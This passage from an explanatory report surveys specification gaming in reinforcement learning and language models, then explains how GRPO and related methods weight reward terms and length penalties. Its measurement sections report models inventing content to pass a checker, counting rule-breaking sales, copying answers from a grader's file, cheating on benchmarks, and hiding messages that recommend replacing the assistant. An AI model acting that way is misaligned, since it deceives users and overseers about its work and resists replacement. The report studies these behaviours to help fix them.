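Other cases have different faults. A simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the people judging it believed it had succeeded. The reward measured how the scene looked rather than whether the hand had grasped the object. Another case involved a false assumption about the environment. A simulated walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it.

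Misweighting is harder to recognise. In three Atari games, agents circled through a loop that repeatedly gave a small reward, much as the boat did in CoastRunners. The small reward may have been too large relative to the rest of the game, but Pan and colleagues describe the loops as suboptimal, so a better-trained agent might have left them without any change to the weights.

Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by April 2020, from existing lists and from other researchers. The collection includes only behaviour that somebody noticed, understood and thought worth reporting. It leaves out rewards that worked and failures that engineers fixed without reporting them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many rewards people tried. The collection probably also favours missing terms over underweighted ones, since a block turned upside down is a more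 striking example than a robot that uses 10% too much energy.

Even the choice of entries depends on judgement, because Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate undesirable solutions from creative ones. They place the flipped block on the same scale as Move 37, a surprising and much admired move by the Go program AlphaGo.

### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Recent measurements concern language models, especially reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders rarely know what rewards the developers used, so they give the finished model a task with a flawed score and count how often it exploits the flaw. This measures the model's tendencies after training but can't show which training weight was wrong.

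In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings of this kind. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. The models they tested included xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

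In the data-entry setting, a model has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can read the program that will check its work. The program requires an entry for every file and a summary of 200 to 500 characters, but does not check whether the summary is true. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

In the sales setting, a model is \$45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. Its emails contain one valid sale, worth about \$30,000, and several that break the rules, such as a colleague's sale. The model can reach the quota only by counting sales that break the rules, so reaching it counts as gaming the task. Two coding settings, one with easy problems and one with hard ones, include a test that expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by giving that answer. In two multiple-choice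 settings, a wrong answer or a misaligned action earns the most reward.

The remaining two settings compare pairs of situations. In one, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link when the customer is rude. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and the researchers measure how much more often it hides a message that recommends replacing it than one that recommends replacing a different assistant. The comparison separates self-serving choices from ordinary mistakes.

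All the frontier models gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. In most settings, at least one model rarely gamed the task, which suggests that the intended behaviour was usually clear, though the researchers accept that some ambiguities may remain.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of an earlier model and a version with further reasoning training, to isolate the effect of training. In all four pairs, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The 32% rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The rise in the other three pairs was at least 56%.

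The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Developers use many coding problems in this kind of training, so the models may have learned to exploit tests during it. They may also have learned a general style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to find. The study can't separate the two explanations because only the companies can inspect the frontier models' training runs. Part of the rise also reflects ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

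Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a much larger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers, exploited its tasks in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, did so in 13.9%. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in all their training after the base model. The effect is in the same direction as the one Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found, but its size clearly depends on the models and the tests.

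Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models, and all of them gamed more overall at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

### Difficulty and weak checks

Thaman's tasks can be solved honestly or through a shortcut. In one, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. One run of o3 finished in two steps by finding a file that the grader used internally and copying the answers from it.

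Across 13 models, the share of cases with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The two models at 0% rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, increases too small to be conclusive on their own, and o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A shortcut with too little advantage to be worth taking on an easy task can become worthwhile on a harder one, so a low exploit rate on easy tasks gives limited assurance about harder ones.

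Better checks reduced exploits far more than a small change in weights probably would. When Thaman hid unnecessary files, protected the grading code and verified each step, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures close particular loopholes, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

An easier remedy is to tell models explicitly not to use the exploit. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but only modestly in the coding ones. They also gave models an alternative when a task was impossible, such as permission to skip a missing article. In the data-entry setting this cut the rate to 7% for Grok and below 3% for all the others, but it worked less well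 in coding. To forbid an exploit, a designer must already have found the omission that allows it. Many exploits are unknown in real use, so the researchers expect instructions against them to work less well there.

### Measurements from late 2026

Newer models still exploit flawed scores. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks. Seven agents took them in 57% of runs on average, with individual rates from 21% to 76%. Adding a validation rule to the prompt reduced the average only from 60% to 54%.

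*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work, from mathematics to board games. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a clue that leads to forbidden help, such as another candidate's answers. An agent is usually counted as cheating if it opens the answers, but not if it only finds the clue. In one category, the score instead measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion.

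The overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied greatly within a single agent. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games. Short reminders at the end of the prompt had very different effects:

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
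| To do its own work | 4% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Not to cheat | 3% | 13% | 17% | 59% |

The rates are high partly because honest work can't succeed in several of the tasks. The program that checks guesses about where a photograph was taken compares them with a random location, and the one that checks the number of pieces in a jigsaw rejects the correct count. An agent that works honestly on these tasks keeps failing while it has access to a forbidden answer. Thaman's tasks always had an honest solution, which may be one reason his rates are so much lower, although he also tested older models and used a different definition.

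Small changes to a test can also affect how often a model cheats. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test in which the agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do on its own. When they changed one sentence to ask about playing against "other players", the cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1, in twenty games each. For Muse Spark 1.3, replacing its developer's own software for running the agent with a general-purpose program raised the average cheating rate from 42% to 97%.

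A model's exploit rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. A Claude Opus model had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0% on Thaman's standard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models in 21 text games, also found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling such rates. It recommends that researchers report what they counted, what the model could inspect, how many runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

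Phan and colleagues also compared current agents with two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same examples from four tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often even when they found one. This resembles Pan and colleagues' 2022 finding that stronger agents did more harm with the same faulty proxy, but the cause is less clear. Pan and colleagues could change a network's size while keeping the reward fixed, whereas the companies changed both their models and their training between versions.

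## Written weights and effective weights in language-model training

Training algorithms rescale rewards before using them, so a term's effective weight, meaning its influence on the training update, can differ greatly from its weight in the formula. A comparison of returns leaves out this effect, but many published experiments on training small language models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on several reward terms at once show it. Answer length is a good example, because researchers have trained models with no length term, with a mild penalty and with a severe one.

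### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model by comparing several answers to the same prompt. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a prompt, for example 16.
2. Programs or other models score each answer on every reward term, and the algorithm adds up the weighted scores.
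3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the totals typically lie from their average.

If $r_j$ is the total for answer $j$, its advantage is therefore

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change, up to a limit. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model.

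Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths question. A program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and a second model rates its clarity from 0 to 10. Both scores have a weight of 1 in the reward.

| Answer | Correct | Clarity | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each term is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
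| C | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.71 | −1.15 |

Under GRPO, only answer C gets a positive advantage, although it is wrong. Answer A is correct but gets the same negative advantage as D, which is wrong and slightly clearer.

Subtracting the average removes any part of the reward that is the same for every answer. If all four answers were equally clear, clarity would not affect the update, even at a weight of 1,000.

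Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the written weight as well. Suppose all four answers are correct and the reward subtracts 0.01 from the two long ones. The totals are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, so the short answers get an advantage of 0.87 and the long ones −0.87. A penalty of 1 would give the same advantages. The 0.01 penalty hardly matters on prompts where some answers are correct and others wrong, but length alone determines the update on prompts the model always gets right.

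*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for its own length penalty. When almost every answer in a group earns the maximum reward, longer-than-average answers get a negative advantage, however small the penalty is.

### Why the term with the larger spread dominates

In the maths example, clarity varies by 4 points and correctness by only 1, so clarity largely decides the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out this effect in general. They measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage, which is 1 if the advantage follows that term exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. For very large groups and $K$ terms that don't correlate with each other, the correlation for term $i$ is

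$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the term's standard deviation. If two terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.10. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring them shows that the first term accounts for only 4% of the variation in the advantages, although both terms have the same written weight.

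A weight $w_i$ multiplies its term's standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so the term's influence depends on the product $w_i\sigma_i$. Giving the first term a weight of 5 would make the two terms equally influential. But a term's standard deviation differs between prompts and changes as the model learns, so a fixed weight can't keep their influence equal.

Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, divides each term by its standard deviation within the group before adding the terms. With two uncorrelated terms, each term's correlation with the total becomes $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. In the maths example, this raises the correct answer A from −0.71 to 0 and puts the correct answer B level with C.

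The imbalance arises because the larger term dominates the sum, not because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the total. Dividing a whole group by one number leaves correlations unchanged, so each term has the same correlation with the advantage in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this step.

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the methods on a simple task with 50 possible actions and three rewards. Each reward gave the same information about how good an action was, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, 1 or 0.1. The second reward also conflicted slightly with the first. GRPO and Dr. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Normalising helped here because the term with the largest spread was mostly noise.

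### A translation model that stopped writing Japanese

The same researchers trained small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. The reward was the sum of two scores. BLEURT rates the accuracy of a translation, and jReadability rates how easy Japanese text is to read. The jReadability score varied more between answers, so it had more influence under GRPO. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the translations with those of the starting model, taking both accuracy and readability into account.

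| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Under GRPO, the Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it produced a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

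Sampling more answers per prompt increased GRPO's bias towards readability. With the Sarashina model, increasing the number from two to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed.

Ichihara and colleagues treat this as a weakness of GRPO, but the reward was also flawed because it had no term for writing in the right language. The English sentence that GRPO found does score higher, with a total of 1.56 compared with 1.09 for the Japanese translation.

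A further experiment, on translation into Chinese, supports this reading. GRPO again exploited the readability score, and 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% under MO-GRPO. The researchers then added the missing term, a large penalty for output in any other language. GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, about the same as the 71.7% MO-GRPO had achieved without the penalty. With the penalty, MO-GRPO reached 74.0%.

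### Equal influence is also a choice of weights

Dividing a term by its standard deviation is the same as weighting it by $1/\sigma_i$. That may be a sensible starting point when a designer has no reason to value one term above another, but it doesn't reflect the designer's priorities. In the maths example, normalising gives a correct answer (B) the same score as a clearer wrong one (C). A designer who cares more about correctness could double its weight after normalising, which gives B an advantage of 1.44 and C an advantage of −0.29.

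The extra weight has to be applied after normalisation, because Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a term by any positive number beforehand makes no difference to MO-GRPO. This is convenient when a term's scale is arbitrary, but it also removes weights that a designer chose deliberately. If the algorithm treated collisions as a separate term, a penalty of 100 would have the same effect as a penalty of 20. The researchers acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some scores are less reliable. They suggest weighting the normalised terms but leave the choice of weights to future work.

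A simpler method estimates each term's average and spread once, before training, and uses those figures throughout. It also prevented the readability exploit, with results only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Giving each term a reasonable scale may therefore matter more than recalculating the scale for every group, though the right scale varied between collections of text.

Normalising can also amplify noise. Suppose a clarity rater gives four equally clear answers 5.01, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.02. These differences barely affect a plain sum, but after normalisation they have as much influence as the difference between two correct answers and two wrong ones. A term's standard deviation doesn't show whether its variation is meaningful, so normalising by it amplifies small random differences as much as small important ones.

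Terms that oppose each other are also less correlated with the advantage. If two normalised terms have a correlation of $\rho$, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage. This is 0.71 when the terms are uncorrelated, 0.5 when $\rho = -0.5$, and 0 when they are exact opposites, because they cancel.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models on general instructions with one reward term for quality and another for staying close to a reference length. The quality rater tended to favour longer answers, so the terms conflicted. MO-GRPO barely changed the scores of Qwen, one of the models. Quality went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised quality to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. The researchers consider staying near the starting model the right outcome when both terms matter, though a developer who trained the model to improve its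 answers might disagree.

### Different rewards with the same advantage

GRPO can also assign the same advantages whether one answer is slightly better than another or much better. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two reward terms, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer satisfies neither term and the other satisfies one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer satisfies both, the gap in reward doubles but the advantages stay the same. The six possible pairs of totals produce only two different pairs of advantages.

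GDPO normalises each term separately, as MO-GRPO does, then multiplies each by its weight and adds them. In the example, an answer that satisfies both terms gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. GDPO then normalises the sum across all the prompts in a training batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger. Some training runs failed without this final step.

Normalising each term separately doesn't preserve every difference between answers. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that each satisfy exactly one of the two terms, and they expect GDPO to give them non-zero advantages. But with equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of 0, because one term is 1 whenever the other is 0, so their normalised scores cancel.

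GDPO was tested against GRPO on models learning to use software tools. Correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3, and an answer in the required format earned 1. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 30.2% over five runs with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO.

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation can distinguish more reward combinations than ordinary GRPO, but it did worse. Its accuracy was 29.3%, and none of its answers had the correct format. The number of distinct advantages therefore doesn't predict how well a method will work. The variant probably failed because the correctness reward had a much larger range than the format reward. Ordinary GRPO enlarges a format difference when the answers are equally correct, while the variant leaves it small.

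### When the easier reward wins

Liu and colleagues next trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A correct answer earned 1, and any answer within the limit earned a length reward of 1, even if wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO.

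The researchers then lowered the weight of the length reward for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, followed by the share of its answers over the limit. Before training, its accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length reward only if correct | GDPO, length reward only if correct |
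|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Cutting the weight of the ordinary length reward by three quarters left at least 95% of answers within the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise an easy reward almost regardless of its weight, unless the weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

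A simpler explanation is that the model gave up accuracy for brevity because the written reward made that exchange worthwhile. Training with GRPO at a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and brought another 83.5% of answers within the limit. Dividing 5.2 by 83.5 gives a break-even weight of about 0.06, above which the shorter answers earn more reward on these benchmark figures. All four weights that the researchers tried were above this level, and much smaller weights might have produced a different result.

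### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

An alternative to lowering the weight, which Liu and colleagues also used, is to give the length reward only if the answer is correct. With the ordinary length reward and equal weights, a short wrong answer scores 1, the same as a long correct one. With the conditional reward, the wrong answer scores 0, the long correct answer 1 and the short correct answer 2.

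This change had a larger effect than any of the weights. At a length weight of 1, it raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. More answers exceeded the limit, presumably because a model that can't solve a problem gains nothing by stopping early. The weights also had more predictable effects, as each reduction now raised the share of long answers under both algorithms, although GDPO's share changed little below a weight of 0.75.

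AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, the conditioned reward at a weight of 1 raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%, but left GRPO's at 68.3%.

A conditional reward gives no guidance on answers that fail its condition. If a length reward applies only to correct answers, a model that almost never solves a problem almost never receives it. This condition suits a designer who wants accuracy first, but not one who has to keep every answer within a fixed length limit.

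In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a third reward term, for code that runs without errors. With GRPO, adding this term cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 14.1% to 3.9% and slightly raised the share of tests passed, from 63.2% to 65.6%. But the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 14.2% to 19.3%. The new term reduced the relative influence of the existing ones, although their written weights had not changed.

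### Answer length without a penalty

Developers usually left length out of the reward before they began penalising it, and whether answers grew depended on the task. Li and colleagues trained two chat models with a reward model, which rates answers as a person might. Reward models tend to rate longer answers higher, so length affected the reward even though it was not a term. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, the larger model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

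Some of the extra length was of little use. On another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its length-corrected score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar growth in answer length at Tencent. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. On open-ended prompts, the answers kept getting longer without more substantial reasoning behind them. The longer answers earned higher ratings, but the models didn't learn to think through a question, which was the purpose of the training.

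In maths, where a program checks the final answer, the effect on answer length was mixed. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone, its answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, but shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 on the harder AIME problems of 2024. A limit of 16,384 tokens during training may explain the difference. An answer that reaches the limit before its conclusion receives no reward, which penalises length on hard problems even without a length term.

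Extra reasoning helps, but with diminishing returns. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut a model's reasoning short on MATH500 and asked for an immediate answer. With the first 75% of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning. With half, it solved about three quarters of them, and with a quarter, almost half. A length penalty can therefore remove some unnecessary reasoning, but if it is too strong it will also remove reasoning that the model needs.

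### What happens as the length penalty grows

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how severe such a penalty can be. The method records the model's shortest correct answer so far to each training problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record, and a reduced credit $c$ otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0. Lowering $c$ makes the length penalty harsher.

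Suppose a longer approach succeeds with probability $p_L$ and a shorter one, within the limit, with probability $p_S$. Their expected rewards are $c\,p_L$ and $p_S$, so the shorter approach earns more whenever

$$p_S > c\,p_L .$$

At a credit of 0.7, the reward favours the shorter approach even if it lowers the chance of success by almost 30%. At 0.5, the reduction can be almost half, and at 0 it can be any size as long as the shorter approach sometimes works. The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters follow this order.

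| Credit for long correct answers | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

At a credit of 0, the model wrote very short answers that were mostly wrong. The moving limit probably made this worse, because a lucky guess can set a record that no proper solution meets, and the record never rises.

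Bian and colleagues chose a credit of 0.5 as the best balance. One of their measures, accuracy per thousand tokens, was 23.3 at 0.5 and 14.7 at 0.7, but 61.4 at 0, where the model had collapsed. A designer who picked the weight by this ratio alone would choose the worst model, so the measure used to tune a reward can be exploited in the same way as the reward.

ExpThink also changes how GRPO normalises rewards. It divides by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation. When Bian and colleagues restored the standard deviation and kept the credit at 0.5, AIME answers grew from 5,350 to 8,696 tokens and accuracy rose from 28.8% to 35.4%. MATH-500 answers also grew, from 1,417 to 1,870 tokens, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 77.4%. Both runs used the same written reward, so only the normalisation changed how strongly length counted.

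Li and colleagues use a milder penalty in their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3). It multiplies the reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the group's average:

$$R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5 and one of half that length earns 0.67. The shorter approach therefore earns more even if it succeeds up to 25% less often. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the acceptable loss is about 12%, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is under 5%.

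They tried five values on the same model as Bian and colleagues, though the starting figures differ because the tests did.

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| No penalty | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
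| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 1 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |

A moderate penalty produced shorter answers and higher accuracy than no penalty. Li and colleagues suggest that long answers spread the training signal over many tokens that contribute little, so shorter ones let the model learn more from each reward. Shorter answers are also less likely to reach the length limit during training. At $\alpha = 1$ the penalty was too strong, but accuracy did not collapse as it did under ExpThink's harshest setting, because a long correct answer still received some reward.

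### Additive, multiplicative and correct-only penalties

The simplest way to combine a length penalty with the main reward is to subtract the penalty from every answer's reward. If a problem is so hard that all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the short wrong answers get a large positive advantage, and the model learns to give up quickly on hard problems.

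Multiplying avoids this because a wrong answer with a reward of 0 still has 0 after any rescaling, so length doesn't affect the update until some answers succeed. Li and colleagues found that every additive weight they tried quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward, while with multiplication the task reward kept rising.

Additive terms don't always do so much damage. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary additive length reward, and its accuracy over five sets of problems was 68.3%, compared with 68.0% before training. That reward had a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, so unlike a penalty that always favours shorter answers, it did not reward shortening an answer that already met the limit.

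Another option is to apply the penalty only to correct answers. If answers score either 0 or 1, this is equivalent to multiplication, because both leave wrong answers at 0 and reduce the reward for long correct ones. Han and colleagues use a version in which the shortest correct answer in a group earns the largest length bonus, the longest earns the smallest, and wrong answers earn none.

Such a penalty can still be badly scaled. Under Han and colleagues' formula, the bonuses for two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens can differ by almost the maximum. Li and colleagues identify a similar fault in Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers and divides each difference in length by the standard deviation of the group's lengths. On an easy problem, where answers have similar lengths, a few extra tokens can greatly increase the penalty. The table compares methods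 that Li and colleagues tested after 800 training steps.

| Length control | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
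| Arora and Zanette's penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed limits hurt accuracy mainly on hard problems, which need long answers, while Arora and Zanette's penalty hurt it mainly on easier ones. Cutting that penalty's weight to a twentieth of its original value restored some accuracy on MATH500 but barely changed answer length. GRPO's normalisation can explain this, because the written weight cancels out whenever all the answers in a group are correct. GR3 had the highest accuracy, though its own developers ran the comparison.

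Penalties that apply only to correct answers are harder to use in chat, where a reward model scores answers on a continuous scale instead of marking them correct or incorrect. Li and colleagues tried penalising only answers that scored above a threshold. Every threshold led to lower rewards than training without a penalty, and to shorter answers than the starting model's. Multiplying the reward by a length term needs no threshold, because the effect of length grows steadily with the quality of the answer. With GR3, the larger chat model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto and averaged 1,178 tokens per answer, half as many as the model trained without a penalty.

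However, multiplying the reward by a length factor works only if the reward is never negative. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1, and the factor is 0.5 for long answers and 0.8 for short ones. A long wrong answer would then score −0.5 and a short one −0.8, so the model would learn to write longer wrong answers. Li and colleagues avoid this by converting the reward model's scores to numbers between 0 and 1.

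Zeng and colleagues' reward model gives scores from −5 to 5, and they subtract a length penalty from the score. For answers between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the penalty is 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens, so a one-point gain in quality offsets the penalty for 2,000 extra tokens. The penalty jumps from zero to about half a point once an answer passes 1,024 tokens. A second penalty applies when the answer is over 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before it, which discourages long answers based on little reasoning.

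The right penalty strength, $\alpha$, depends on the kind of reward. Li and colleagues set it by running a short trial and choosing the largest value at which an answer with the highest reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for maths and programming but 0.00133 for chat, about 250 times smaller. Chat scores within a group probably lie much closer together than the 0s and 1s of a maths checker, so a much weaker penalty can reverse their order.

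## Penalties on change: side effects and distance from a reference policy

A designer can add a missing term to a reward only after thinking of it. Some researchers instead use a general penalty on change to cover whatever the designer omitted. The penalty can apply to altering the world or to departing from behaviour that was already acceptable. Both versions approximate the restriction that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved safe, in which the agent leaves every omitted attribute as it was. The designer still has to decide what counts as change and how heavily to penalise it.

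### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build such a penalty from a baseline, which is a state to compare the current one with, and a measure of deviation from it. If $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the baseline, the reward at each step becomes

$$r - \lambda\, d(s; s').$$

One simple measure of deviation is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. However, this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the agent pays no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach every other state. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks by a discount factor for each step of the quickest route. With $|S|$ states in total, the measure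 is

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

If there is no discounting and actions have predictable results, this is the fraction of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now.

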